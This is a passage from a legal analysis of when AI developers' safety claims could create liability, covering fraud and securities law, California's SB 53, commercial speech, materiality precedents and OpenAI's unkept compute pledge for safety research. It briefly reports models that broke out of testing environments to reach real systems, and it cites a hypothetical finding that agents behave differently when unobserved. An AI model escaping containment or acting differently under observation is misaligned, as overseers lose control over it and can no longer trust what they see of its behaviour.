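- the defendant made a false statement of fact;
- the defendant knew it was false, or made it recklessly, without caring whether it was true;
- the defendant intended the claimant to rely on it;
- the claimant reasonably did rely on it;
- the claimant suffered damage as a result.

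Dana meets the second requirement if she knew the test had been skipped, but probably not if she only assumed it had been run, unless she had noticed signs of trouble and ignored them. Many states recognise a lesser claim, negligent misrepresentation, for a false statement of existing fact made without reasonable grounds. That claim would cover a careless assumption, but the claimant would still have to prove that they relied on the statement.

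Proving reliance is the main obstacle for most users, since hardly anybody reads a safety framework before subscribing to a chatbot. Reliance is easier to prove for a bank whose procurement team asked for the system card and approved the purchase because of it. Fraud law also protects people who are not customers, such as a researcher who took a job because of what the company told her. A successful claimant can recover damages and, in serious cases, punitive damages.

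Investors have a separate claim under Rule 10b-5, a federal rule against fraud in the purchase or sale of securities. It forbids untrue statements of material fact and misleading half-truths. In *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), the US Supreme Court required an intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud, and most federal appeal courts also accept severe recklessness. Courts are often reluctant to combine what one employee knew with what another employee said. If Dana wrote her sentence honestly and the head of testing never saw it, an investor may be unable to show that the company intended to deceive.

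A private claimant must have bought or sold the securities, relied on the statement and lost money because of it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the rule for the government, does not have to prove reliance or loss. It can seek penalties and make a defendant give up its profits.

Rule 10b-5 covers "any security", including shares in a private company, so it applies to funding rounds and sales of shares by employees. This matters because Anthropic's shares only began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and OpenAI does not plan to list until next year, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* (2026). When a company's shares trade on an efficient public market, courts presume that investors relied on its public statements through the share price. Someone who bought private shares in 2024 cannot use this presumption and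 must show that the statement reached and influenced him. Large investors may be able to show this from their records, but they often received internal documents too, so the company can argue that they knew the truth.

Anthropic now faces a stricter rule for the documents it filed to sell its shares to the public. Section 11 of the Securities Act makes a company liable for a material misstatement in its registration statement even if everyone involved was honest, which gives Anthropic a strong reason to disclose bad news. Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*, reports that the filing described four models that had broken out of their testing environments and reached real computer systems. An investor who read that before buying shares would struggle to argue that Anthropic had hidden it.

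### How the laws compare

The table runs from laws that ignore the company's state of mind to those that require deceit or something close to it.

| Law | State of mind required | Who may sue | What they can obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act, section 5 | None | FTC | Order to stop; repayment only by a harder route; usually no penalty for a first violation |
| UCL | None | Public prosecutors; private persons who lost money or property | Injunction and restitution; prosecutors also get up to $2,500 per violation |
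| Other states' consumer acts | Usually none | Attorneys general; usually consumers too | Varies, often including damages |
| False Advertising Law | Knew, or should have known with reasonable care | As under the UCL | As under the UCL |
| **SB 53** | **None, but a statement both honest and reasonable is exempt** | **California's attorney general** | **Up to $1 million per violation, from large developers only** |
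| Common-law fraud | Knowledge or recklessness, and intent that others rely | Anyone who relied and suffered damage | Damages, sometimes punitive |
| Rule 10b-5 | Intent to deceive, or severe recklessness | SEC; people who bought or sold securities | Damages; the SEC can also seek penalties and profits |

SB 53 is no harsher on an honest mistake than the law California already had. A company that sincerely and reasonably told its customers something false about its safeguards could have lost under the UCL in 2024, while the same statement might qualify for SB 53's exception today. SB 53 is broader, however, because it applies even when nobody was selling anything. The FTC Act, the UCL and the False Advertising Law cover commercial deception, so a developer can defend against all three by arguing that its statement was not commercial speech.

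### Commercial speech and the Nike case

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects commercial speech less than other speech. A government may ban false or misleading commercial statements outright. To regulate the content of other speech, it normally has to show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly drawn. A company accused of lying on a blog will therefore want a court to treat the blog as a contribution to public debate rather than commercial speech.

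Nike tried this argument. In 1996 and 1997, journalists and activists alleged that workers in the Asian factories that made its shoes were underpaid and abused. Nike responded in press releases, letters to newspapers and a letter to university presidents and athletic directors, claiming among other things that the workers earned on average double the local minimum wage. Kasky sued, alleging that several of Nike's claims were false. The lower courts dismissed his case because they considered the statements part of a public debate.

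The California Supreme Court reversed the dismissal by four votes to three. To decide whether speech was commercial, it considered the speaker, the audience and the content. A commercial speaker is typically someone who sells goods or services. A commercial audience is likely buyers, or people such as reporters and reviewers who may influence them. Commercial content is factual claims about the speaker's own business, products or services, made to promote sales. The court included claims about how a company makes its products, so a claim about factory conditions could qualify.

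On the facts Kasky alleged, Nike met all three conditions. The universities bought its shoes, and one of its letters to an editor urged shoppers to remember Nike's record on factories. The court reasoned that a company can easily check facts about its own operations, and that it will keep speaking to promote sales even if it must take care to be accurate. Nike's views on globalization kept full protection, even though they appeared in the same documents as its claims about wages.

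Justice Chin objected in dissent that the ruling handicapped one side of an important debate, because Nike's critics could make the same kind of mistake without facing the same liability. The objection has some force for AI safety, where developers also argue in public with critics who can be careless about facts. But developers have access to their own test logs, which critics usually can't see.

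The majority did not decide whether Nike had said anything false, and no court ever did. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but dismissed it in 2003 without a ruling, and the parties settled. The California ruling binds the state's lower courts but not courts in other states. The FTC (2016) also limits itself to commercial speech, which it identifies using factors from its 1988 *R.J. Reynolds* case. That case concerned a tobacco company's advertisement, written like an editorial, about a study of smoking and heart disease. The FTC held that the advertisement could be commercial speech, so discussing science does not by itself exempt a company from FTC action.

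#### A research blog post

Suppose a developer's researchers publish a post about AI agents on the company's website. The post includes the sentences "we monitor every agent we run" and "agents often behave differently when they think nobody is watching."

The developer sells access to its models, so it is a commercial speaker. The sentence about monitoring is a factual claim about the developer's own operations, much like Nike's claims about wages, and the developer can check it. The second sentence is a scientific finding and looks much less commercial, though it could become commercial speech if the developer presented it as a reason to buy its product.

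The hard part is proving who the intended audience was. The developer would say that it was writing for other researchers, so a claimant would look for evidence that it also had customers in mind, as Nike did when it wrote to the newspaper. The evidence might be that the post went up on the day of a product launch and ended with a link to a sign-up page, or that the sales team sent it to banks that asked about security. With such evidence, the sentence about monitoring would probably count as commercial speech, though it probably would not in a paper for an academic conference. A system card is an easier case for the claimant, because it describes a product on sale and business customers read it.

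#### A promise to a government

A letter to the White House promising to test models before release is, on its own, a weak basis for a claim under these laws. It comes from a commercial speaker and concerns that speaker's products. But officials deciding how to regulate AI are not acting as customers, and the letter makes a promise about future conduct rather than a plain statement of fact about present operations.

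However, the White House announced the commitments publicly, and a company that advertises its participation is also talking to customers. In the Nike case, the court held that an advertisement aimed mainly at consumers is still commercial even if the company also hopes to influence lawmakers. It did not consider a statement aimed mainly at lawmakers that the company hopes consumers will notice. It also left open whether a statement is commercial when it only partly meets one of the court's three conditions.

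A 2025 California appeal decision, *Weather Group v. McDonald's*, may point towards a narrower reading of the Nike ruling. Go Syfert's *Kasky v. Nike, Inc*, an automated index of citations, lists the decision, in which the court appears to have distinguished McDonald's statements from Nike's because McDonald's were not about labour practices. If courts confine the Nike ruling in this way, promises about public goals will be harder to challenge. Even then, a company that tells customers on a sales page "we have kept all our White House commitments" makes a factual claim about its own conduct. That claim can be deceptive even if the original promise was not commercial speech.

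SB 53 avoids this problem in its text because it applies regardless of audience, but the problem may return in court. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the US Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military honours, which shows that the Constitution can protect even deliberate falsehoods outside commerce. A developer penalised for what it told a legislator would probably cite that case. The state could answer that SB 53 protects the public from physical danger and that only the developer knows the facts.

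### Time limits

A claim can also fail because it is filed too late. Some limitation periods begin when the company makes the statement, and others when the claimant discovers, or should have discovered, that it was false.

| Law | Time limit | When it begins |
|---|---|---|
| FTC Act | None for an order to stop; generally three years for repayment | The deceptive act |
| UCL | Four years | Usually the claimant's loss; sometimes discovery |
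| False Advertising Law | Three years | For prosecutors seeking penalties, discovery |
| SB 53 | None stated; probably one year | Probably the violation |
| Common-law fraud, California | Three years | Discovery |
| Common-law fraud, New York | Six years, or two from discovery if that is later | The fraud |
| Rule 10b-5, private suits | Two years, and never more than five from the violation | Discovery |

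Other states' consumer acts set their own limitations periods, often three or four years. The entry for SB 53 is an inference from California's general rule for penalties owed to the state. If that inference is right, the attorney general has little time to discover and investigate a false statement, which is another reason to sue under the UCL instead.

To see how much the starting point matters, suppose that on 1 March 2024 a developer falsely tells a customer that outside experts have tested its model. The customer signs a contract that day, and a newspaper reveals the truth on 1 March 2026. The FTC would have to start proceedings by 1 March 2027 to seek repayment. A UCL claim could be filed until March 2028, or later if the court counted from discovery. The customer could sue for fraud in California until March 2029. An investor who bought shares because of the same statement would have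 until March 2028.

Press reports can trigger "discovery" and start the time limit for suing, even without a confession, if a reasonably careful person would have looked into them. Publicity about an episode can therefore shorten the time left to sue over it. Old statements pose a different problem for the FTC, which can get an injunction from a federal court only if it has reason to believe that the company is breaking the law or is about to. A single false claim from 2023 that the company has since withdrawn may not be enough.

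### The FTC's inquiry

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. It had opened the inquiry that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reported that, according to a senior official, the inquiry concerned alleged unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers.

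Capelouto and Gold (2026) reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that the inquiry also covers METR, the nonprofit evaluator. METR may matter mainly as a witness, because Section 5 applies to companies run for profit and both developers had used METR to analyse safety incidents involving their agents.

On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that each demand is about 50 pages long and asks for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson told Curi that individuals at other AI companies had received similar demands, but did not name them.

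An investigator looking for deception would want marketing materials, which show what a company told its customers, and incident records, which show what happened. The same documents would help an investigator looking for unfairness, which the FTC can establish without a false statement. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The FTC could therefore challenge how a company contained its agents even if the company had never described its containment measures. It would still have to identify injury to consumers, which may be difficult when the victim of a break-in is another technology company.

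Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said in September that companies must answer for the harm their chatbots cause, and that the logs showed systems following instructions, not acting on their own. If the FTC adopts that account, developers will find it harder to blame incidents on unpredictable model behaviour.

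Anthropic told prospective investors that the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design. OpenAI has said it will work constructively with the FTC. Infobae reported that, by 4 November, the agency had not announced formal action against either company or a date for the testimony. ABC News noted that FTC investigations can lead to civil penalties. But if this one ends in a finding of deception under section 5 alone, the first result is more likely to be an order controlling what the company may say about safety, with penalties if it breaks that order.

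## Whether a safety claim is material

A developer accused of making a false safety claim will often argue that the claim was too vague, or too remote from anyone's decision, to be material. No known court ruling addresses that argument for a safety framework or a system card. The best guide is how courts have treated similar claims by coal mining companies, an oil company, a software firm and a health insurer.

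### The tests for consumers, investors and regulators

The FTC considers a claim material if it is likely to affect what consumers choose or do about a product. If a claim is material, the FTC treats injury as likely, because consumers would probably have chosen differently if they had known the truth. It presumes that some claims are material, including express claims and claims that significantly involve health or safety. A developer that writes "outside experts test every model before release" would have to rebut that presumption with evidence that its customers didn't care about the testing.

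The presumption that safety claims are material applies more clearly to a car's brakes than to catastrophic risk. Bad brakes endanger the buyer, whereas a model that could help a stranger make a biological weapon endangers a subscriber no more than anyone else. A developer could argue that the FTC didn't have this kind of safety in mind, but the presumption that express claims are material would still apply.

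California courts treat a claim as material if a reasonable person would consider it important when deciding what to do. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), the California Supreme Court let buyers sue over locks labelled "Made in U.S.A." that contained foreign parts, although nobody said the locks worked badly. The court accepted that some buyers care how and where a company makes its products. By the same reasoning, a subscriber could care whether her chatbot comes from a careful company, even if a careless company's chatbot would answer her questions just as well.

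A fact is material to investors if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important, or that it would have significantly altered the "total mix" of available information. If the fact concerns an event that may never happen, courts follow the US Supreme Court's decision in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) and weigh the event's probability against its magnitude. A 1% chance of losing $50 billion is an expected loss of $500 million, which most investors would want to know about. But nobody can estimate the odds of an AI catastrophe that precisely, so experts for each side would probably give very different figures.

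SB 53 doesn't define "materially", and no court has interpreted the word. A court could borrow the test for lying to the federal government, under which a false statement is material if it could have influenced an official decision, whether or not it did. That test would suit the confidential risk summaries that large developers send to the state. For a blog post, a court might ask whether the truth would have changed the public's understanding of the risk. Both tests are easier for the state to meet than the consumer test, because neither depends on anyone buying anything.

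Developers may prefer to read "materially false" as "substantially false". If a company says that experts spent 40 hours trying to get around its safeguards, and they spent 38, the statement is false, but the error is too small to matter. If they spent four hours, the error is large by any standard. The act also requires large developers to publish any "material modification" to their frameworks, where "material" seems to mean important. A court may require both a substantial error and an important subject.

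### Massey Energy's injury rate

Massey Energy, a coal company, told investors that it was a "recognized industry leader in safety" and put safety first and production second. It also published a yearly rate of injuries that caused miners to miss work, which fell from 2.05 in 2007 to 1.67 in 2009. On 5 April 2010, an explosion at its Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. That September, Massey admitted that it had understated its injury rates. The corrected rate for 2009 was 2.33, about 40% higher than reported.

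Investors sued under Rule 10b-5. They alleged that regulators had cited the mine more than 500 times in 2009 and shut down parts of it 54 times, and that guards had warned managers whenever an inspector arrived. Miners testified to Congress that the company discouraged injured workers from filling in the paperwork needed to count their injuries.

Massey replied that its statements about commitment and leadership were *puffery*, the legal term for vague boasts that no reasonable person relies on. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia, in *In re Massey Energy Co. Securities Litigation*, refused to dismiss the case in March 2012. The injury rate was easier to rule on because Massey had promoted it in press releases, financial filings and presentations to analysts, which suggested that the company thought investors cared about it.

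More surprisingly, the general statements also survived. The judge reasoned that a court could determine whether they were true because they described past achievements and current goals rather than predictions. Massey had also linked safety to its commercial success, telling investors that "a safe mine is a profitable mine".

Massey also argued that investors could have looked up its violations on the regulator's website. The West Virginia court said that public information excuses a misleading statement only if it reached people with enough "intensity and credibility" to correct the false impression. The court left whether it had done so as a question of fact for later. A court could respond the same way to an AI developer that praises its safeguards in a launch post but admits a failed test deep inside a system card.

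At this stage, a judge has to assume that the allegations are true, so the ruling means only that a jury could have found the statements false and material. The investors' case settled for $265 million before a jury could consider it, according to Labaton's *In re Massey Energy Co. Securities Litigation* (2014), a summary by the investors' law firm. In 2015 a criminal jury convicted Massey's former chief executive, Don Blankenship, of conspiring to break mine safety rules, but acquitted him of charges that he had lied to investors and regulators about safety.

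Other judges have been stricter about general statements. A&O Shearman's *Southern District Of New York Pares Claims In Putative Class Action* (2022) describes a suit against Peabody Energy, another coal company, over its safety practices and a fire at one of its mines. The judge let claims about the fire itself proceed but dismissed those about Peabody's statements before the fire, which he considered puffery or too general to be material.

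### BP's claims of progress

BP's case is useful because one judge sorted dozens of the company's safety statements. After a 2005 explosion at its Texas City refinery, BP set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US Secretary of State. The panel reported in January 2007 that BP had not made process safety (preventing fires, explosions and leaks, as opposed to trips and falls) a core value. It made ten recommendations, and BP repeatedly told investors that it was carrying them out. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded, killing eleven workers and causing a huge oil spill.

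The table shows some of BP's statements and how the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas ruled on them in February 2012, in *In re BP p.l.c. Securities Litigation*.

| BP's statement | What investors alleged | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| "Safety remains our number one priority" | BP expanded deepwater drilling without adequate safety procedures | Too vague |
| "We are making good progress in addressing the recommendations of the Baker Panel" | The disaster repeated earlier failures | Claim could proceed |
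| BP could recover about 491,721 barrels of spilled oil a day | 49 days into the spill it was recovering 15,000 a day | Claim could proceed |
| "BP does not tolerate retaliation against workers who raise safety concerns" | BP fired an engineer who had raised concerns | Claim could proceed |
| Safe operations "come first whatever cost efficiency measures we undertake" | BP laid off staff and cut safety budgets | Investors had not adequately alleged that it was false |

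The first two statements are both about commitment to safety, but the court could measure only the second against a standard, the Baker Panel's recommendations, which BP had publicly adopted. The judge quoted an earlier case that called general talk of progress "too squishy, too untethered to anything measurable". A safety framework could serve as the standard for an AI developer. "We take safety seriously" resembles BP's first statement, and "we followed our framework for this model" resembles the second, unless the framework is so loose that no conduct could violate it.

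BP's repetition also counted against it, because the judge held that a company can repeat a promise of progress so often that it becomes a statement of present compliance. But BP also said repeatedly that safety was its number one priority, and the court still found that claim too vague. Repetition seems to help a claimant only when the repeated statement is fairly definite.

Investors could rely on statements BP had addressed to others. The figure of 491,721 barrels came from a spill response plan filed with a regulator, and the statement about retaliation came from testimony to Congress. A developer's letter to a government, though a weak basis for a consumer claim, may therefore be more useful to an investor if it is public.

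The BP statement closest to "we follow our safety framework" was "We document and rigorously follow procedures for safe and effective operating." One footnote in the ruling lists it among statements too vague to support a claim, but another allows a claim over it because the investors had alleged serious gaps in BP's engineering documents. A developer whose framework names particular tests would have a harder time arguing that its own statement was too vague.

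The investors' claim about BP's cost cutting failed because they lacked evidence connecting the cuts to safety. They alleged layoffs, a reorganization and the departure of a senior drilling executive who had disagreed with BP about its commitment to process safety. The judge said a company could try to save money while putting safety first. Critics of AI developers often point to departures too, but a court might want evidence that a departure led to a specific lapse, such as a test the company didn't run.

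In February 2013 the same judge let investors proceed on 19 of 29 alleged misstatements, according to *Court Allows CPMs BP Securities Lawsuit to Move Forward* by Cotchett, Pitre & McCarthy, a firm that represented some of the investors. But he refused to let people who had bought shares before the explosion sue as a class, and an appeal court agreed in 2015. One difficulty was that some of these people might have bought the shares even if they had known the true risk. The Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse lists the case as settled, with a final judgment in February 2017. The settlement covered people who had bought after the explosion, so the investors who relied on BP's earlier safety claims got nothing from it, even though they had persuaded a judge that some of those claims could be material.

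### SolarWinds's security page

SolarWinds sells software for managing computer networks. In 2020 the public learned that hackers had hidden malicious code in its updates, and in October 2023 the SEC sued the company and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown. Part of the case concerned the Security Statement on the company's website, which told customers that SolarWinds gave access to sensitive data only to people who needed it and enforced the use of complex passwords.

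The SEC alleged that SolarWinds gave out access on a "largely indiscriminate basis" and that Brown and the company knew it. In July 2024 a federal judge dismissed most of the SEC's case but let the claims about the Security Statement proceed. *Court Dismisses Most of SEC's Claims Against SolarWinds* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024) explains that the judge considered the alleged failures of access control "undeniably material" because SolarWinds served customers "for whom computer security was paramount". He dismissed claims over more general assurances about security in press releases, blog posts and podcasts.

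SolarWinds is the closest of these cases to a dispute over an AI developer's safety claims. The company described its internal practices on a public web page, and its own staff allegedly knew that the description was wrong. The page was aimed at customers, but it counted under securities law because investors could read it too.

In November 2025 the parties agreed to end the case permanently, so the SEC's allegations will not be tested at trial (SEC, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown*, 2025). The agency described this as an exercise of its discretion. The dismissal did not overturn the 2024 ruling, which other claimants can still cite, but it may mean that the SEC is now less interested in bringing such cases.

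### Cigna's code of ethics

The health insurer Cigna said in its code of ethics that employees should act with integrity and obey the law, and said in its annual reports that it had policies for complying with the rules. In January 2016, the US agency that runs Medicare barred Cigna from enrolling new customers in some of its plans because of serious compliance failures. Investors sued Cigna but lost the case.

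In *Singh v. Cigna Corp*, Cabranes (2019), writing for a federal appeals court in New York, called the suit an attempt to present mismanagement as securities fraud. He wrote that generic statements about compliance "do not invite reasonable reliance". Simpson Thacher (2019) notes that the court considered Cigna's code of ethics a textbook example of puffery.

The court distinguished an earlier case, *Meyer v. JinkoSolar* (2014), in which a Chinese solar panel maker had described its pollution control equipment and round-the-clock monitoring teams while, according to investors, its factory was failing to prevent serious pollution. Those details made JinkoSolar's statements potentially misleading, whereas Cigna had given few details and stressed how complicated the regulations were. Dorsey & Whitney (2019) point out that the comparison in effect shows companies how to word their compliance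 statements.

An AI developer could make its safety statements hard to challenge by writing that safety is difficult, that its methods are evolving and that it aims to reduce risk.

### The verdict against Meta

These rulings all concern investors, and courts often expect investors to discount a company's optimism. A consumer may reasonably take the word "safe" more literally. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta violated the state's Unfair Practices Act and imposed $375 million in penalties. The state argued that Meta misled the public about how safe its platforms were for children, contrasting the company's public assurances with internal warnings. Meta denied wrongdoing and said it would appeal.

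The verdict shows that an attorney general can persuade a jury to penalise a technology company for safety claims, but it is a limited precedent for AI developers. A jury doesn't explain its reasoning, and courts in other states don't have to follow a New Mexico verdict. The subject of the claims also matters, because a parent deciding whether to let a child use Instagram has an obvious interest in how Meta deals with predators, while most people choosing a chatbot are probably not thinking about biological weapons.

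### What the stronger claims had in common

Specificity mattered most. The claims that survived usually concerned a number, a named practice or progress against a published standard, though Massey's broader boasts were the main exception. AI developers' claims about particular tests and safeguards are therefore more likely to be found material than their claims about values.

A safety claim's connection to the product or the company's value also helped show that the claim was material. Massey said that safe mines made money, and SolarWinds sold software to customers who needed it to be secure. A developer that sells its models to banks as the safe choice has made a similar connection, but a developer that mentions safety only in a research paper may not have.

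Several of the stronger cases also included evidence that people inside the company knew the truth. Strictly speaking, this evidence concerns falsity and intent, since a fact can be important even if nobody at the company has noticed it, but in practice it can also support materiality. If managers spent weeks arguing about a failed test and then decided not to mention it, a court may infer that they expected outsiders to care.

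### Evidence that AI safety claims affect decisions

There is little evidence that safety claims affect which chatbot ordinary users choose. People often tell pollsters that they worry about AI, but this doesn't establish that safety claims influence their choice. No public study seems to have isolated the effect of a safety framework or a research pledge on subscriptions.

A claimant could commission a survey experiment. In a typical one, 500 people might see a developer's sales page with the disputed claim and another 500 the same page without it. If 40% of the first group said they would subscribe, against 34% of the second, the claim would appear to have persuaded about six people in every hundred. The developer would object that people who say they would subscribe may not actually pay. Better evidence might come from the company's own records, such as tests of different sales pages or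 the number of cancellations after a safety incident.

Evidence about business customers should be easier to find, because companies often write down why they chose a supplier. A bank's procurement file might include a security questionnaire, the developer's answers and a note that the system card was satisfactory. But banks probably ask more about data protection and reliability than about whether a model could escape human control. It would help the developer if the disputed claim appeared nowhere in the file.

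Anthropic told investors about its models' escapes from testing environments in the filing for its share sale. Its lawyers evidently thought investors might want to know, but the disclosure is only modest evidence of materiality, since companies also list risks to protect themselves from lawsuits.

Share prices are another kind of evidence, but they are easy to misread. Massey's shares fell by 11.4% on the day after the explosion, but much of that fall may have reflected the cost of the disaster, including lost production and compensation, rather than the discovery that Massey had misdescribed its safety record. The effect of a false safety claim is easiest to measure on a day when the truth comes out and nothing else goes wrong. OpenAI's shares aren't publicly traded, so they have no daily market price to examine.

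Safety researchers are the people most likely to care about promises of safety work. Jan Leike's public complaint when he left OpenAI suggests that a company's priorities can affect whether such researchers stay, but it doesn't prove that a published pledge persuaded anyone to join. A researcher with a rival job offer and emails discussing the pledge would have much better evidence that it influenced their decision.

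### Would anyone have chosen differently?

A developer's best defence is that few people subscribe to a chatbot because of a research pledge. Most subscribers have probably never heard of one. They care about the price, the quality of the answers and perhaps what their colleagues use, and none of that changes if the company gives its safety researchers less computing power than it promised.

Safety claims are arguably material because developers themselves present safety as a reason to trust them. Companies usually put claims in their sales material because they expect them to help, so a developer that has done so would struggle to argue that customers ignored them. The claims can also reach customers indirectly, through a reviewer who calls one company more responsible than another. Under *Kwikset*, a customer is entitled to care about how a company makes its product, even if most other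 customers don't.

This reply is strongest when a sales page or system card describes present safeguards, and weaker when the claim is a pledge in a blog post that the company never used to sell anything.

Under SB 53, subscribers' habits should matter much less. A developer could still argue that a false statement was unimportant, but if the statement appeared in a risk summary that the law required the developer to send to state officials, the developer would have to explain why those officials wouldn't have cared.

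## The unfulfilled pledge of computing power for safety research

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI set up a research team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI thought such systems might arrive within the decade and could lead to human extinction. In the post announcing the team, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Compute means computing power, mostly time on the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, tweeted that this share "is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

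### What the team received

The team lasted about ten months. Leike resigned on 17 May 2024, two days after Sutskever left, and OpenAI then told the remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them.

Four days later, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. They all said the team never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team drew on the company's regular compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could also request "flex" compute between budgets, but senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. The sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and that others, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did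 not respond to Kahn.

The sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. Two former employees have said similar things under their own names. When he left, Leike wrote that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". Saunders (2024) told a Senate committee that the team's leaders and many key researchers resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed.

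The 1–2% figure comes from a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, published in April 2026. *OpenAI #16*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the relevant passages. Four people who worked on or closely with the team put its share of the company's compute at 1–2%, and a researcher on the team said most of that was on the oldest chips. Some researchers believed OpenAI was saving better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. When Leike complained to Murati, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

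These people were well placed to know how much computing power the team received, but they may not have known how much other teams used for related research or how much OpenAI planned to provide in later years.

### OpenAI's replies

On the day Kahn's article appeared, OpenAI (2024) published a statement for the Seoul summit. It said that safety work "has always happened across OpenAI" and listed ten safety practices, but did not mention the 20% pledge.

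In a letter dated 22 July 2024, five senators then asked whether OpenAI planned to honour the commitment and, if not, what percentage of its compute went to safety research (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI would continue to uphold its promise of 20% for safety-related research over multiple years (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). OpenAI also wrote that it had always intended the commitment to cover safety efforts across the company, not just one team. The next day Sam Altman, the chief executive, posted that OpenAI was committed to giving "at least 20% of the computing resources" to safety efforts across the entire company, according to NDTV.

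These replies widened the pledge's purpose from superintelligence alignment to safety in general, which made the pledge easier to keep. Altman also left out the words "secured to date", so a reader could think OpenAI was giving safety a fifth of all its compute, including what it had acquired since 2023.

The replies could create legal problems of their own. Unlike a promise to keep the pledge, a claim to be keeping it is a statement of present fact, which a court could check against OpenAI's records. If nobody at OpenAI was tracking the 20% in August 2024, that claim would be misleading at best. A federal law punishes knowing and wilful lies to Congress, but it covers congressional inquiries only if a committee or similar body has authorised them, and a letter from five individual senators probably doesn't qualify.

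### How much was due, and when

Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023, making its pledge 20 units. The post gave no timetable. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether to expect 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years with the bulk in the fourth. The table shows what each version would have required.

| Reading of the pledge | Due by 17 May 2024 | Due by July 2027 |
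|---|---|---|
| 5 units a year | About 4.3 units | 20 units |
| 2 units a year for three years, then 14 | About 1.7 units | 20 units |
| 1 unit a year for three years, then 17 | About 0.9 units | 20 units |
| 20 units a year | About 17 units | 80 units |

The version requiring 80 units fits the wording least well. It makes sense only if OpenAI's chips could do 100 units of computing in one year and the company was reserving a fifth of those chips for all four years. Some readers may have expected even more. The South China Morning Post left out "to date" and reported that OpenAI was dedicating 20% of the compute "it has secured over the next four years", which sounds as if it includes future purchases.

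The published reports don't establish that OpenAI had fallen behind by May 2024. Kahn's sources compared the team's compute with the full 20 units, but only about 4.3 were due by then if OpenAI was delivering them at an even rate. The New Yorker's figure of 1–2% is a percentage of the company's compute, which may have grown well beyond 100 units. If OpenAI used 100 units in those ten months, the team got one or two, less than half of the 4.3 due. If it used 300, the team got between three and six and may have been on schedule. Old chips also complicate the comparison, because they do less work per hour than new ones.

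Growth in OpenAI's computing supply also makes late delivery more plausible than it sounds. If its yearly supply doubled each year, from 100 units in the first year to 800 in the fourth, 17 units would be only about 2% of the fourth year's supply. OpenAI could therefore neglect the pledge for three years and still fulfil it before July 2027 with a small share of that year's supply. On that reading, nobody can yet say that OpenAI has broken its promise, although a company that meant to deliver late would presumably have a plan to do so.

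### The end of the team and the scope of the pledge

Disbanding the team also doesn't settle whether OpenAI broke its pledge. OpenAI promised the compute for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", called the new team its "chief basic research bet", and expected many teams to contribute. It also moved the team's remaining members into its wider research organisation (Fortune, 2024), where they could have continued the same work.

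But the pledge was narrower than OpenAI's 2024 replies suggested. In the announcement, OpenAI described the team's work as additional to its existing efforts to make current models safer and address risks such as misuse, bias and disinformation. Compute spent on stopping ChatGPT from producing abusive images would therefore not count towards the pledge, while a project on detecting deception in much more capable models would, whichever team ran it. Training today's models with human feedback is a harder case, because OpenAI wrote in the same post that this technique would not work on superintelligent systems.

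If OpenAI can count all its safety work, it may well have used more than 20 units already. If only research on superintelligence counts, OpenAI would need accounts that separate that research from everything else, but Kahn's source said there were never clear metrics for calculating the 20%.

### When a broken promise is fraud

Even if OpenAI never provides the compute, failing to keep a public promise is not in itself fraud. In an older case about a lease, the California Supreme Court wrote, "The mere failure to carry out a promise is not a tort." A tort is a civil wrong that a person can sue over without a contract.

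The exception is promissory fraud. In *Lazar v. Superior Court (Rykoff-Sexton, Inc.)* (1996), the California Supreme Court reasoned that anyone who makes a promise implies that they intend to perform it, and that this implied statement is false if they don't. According to the list quoted in Lawzilla's *Hacienda Del Rio, Inc. vs. David Alley*, a claimant must prove that the promise concerned a material fact, that the defendant did not intend to perform it when they made it, and that they then failed to perform, as well as the intent to induce reliance, the reliance and the damage that any fraud claim requires.

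A careless promise is not enough to support a claim for misrepresentation. In *Tarmann v. State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co* (1991), an insurer allegedly promised to pay for a driver's car repairs as soon as they were finished, then didn't. The California Court of Appeal held that negligent misrepresentation requires a statement about a past or existing fact, and that the insurer's promise was not one. So if OpenAI's leaders announced the 20% pledge without checking whether the company could meet it, but intended to try, their promise was rash but not fraudulent.

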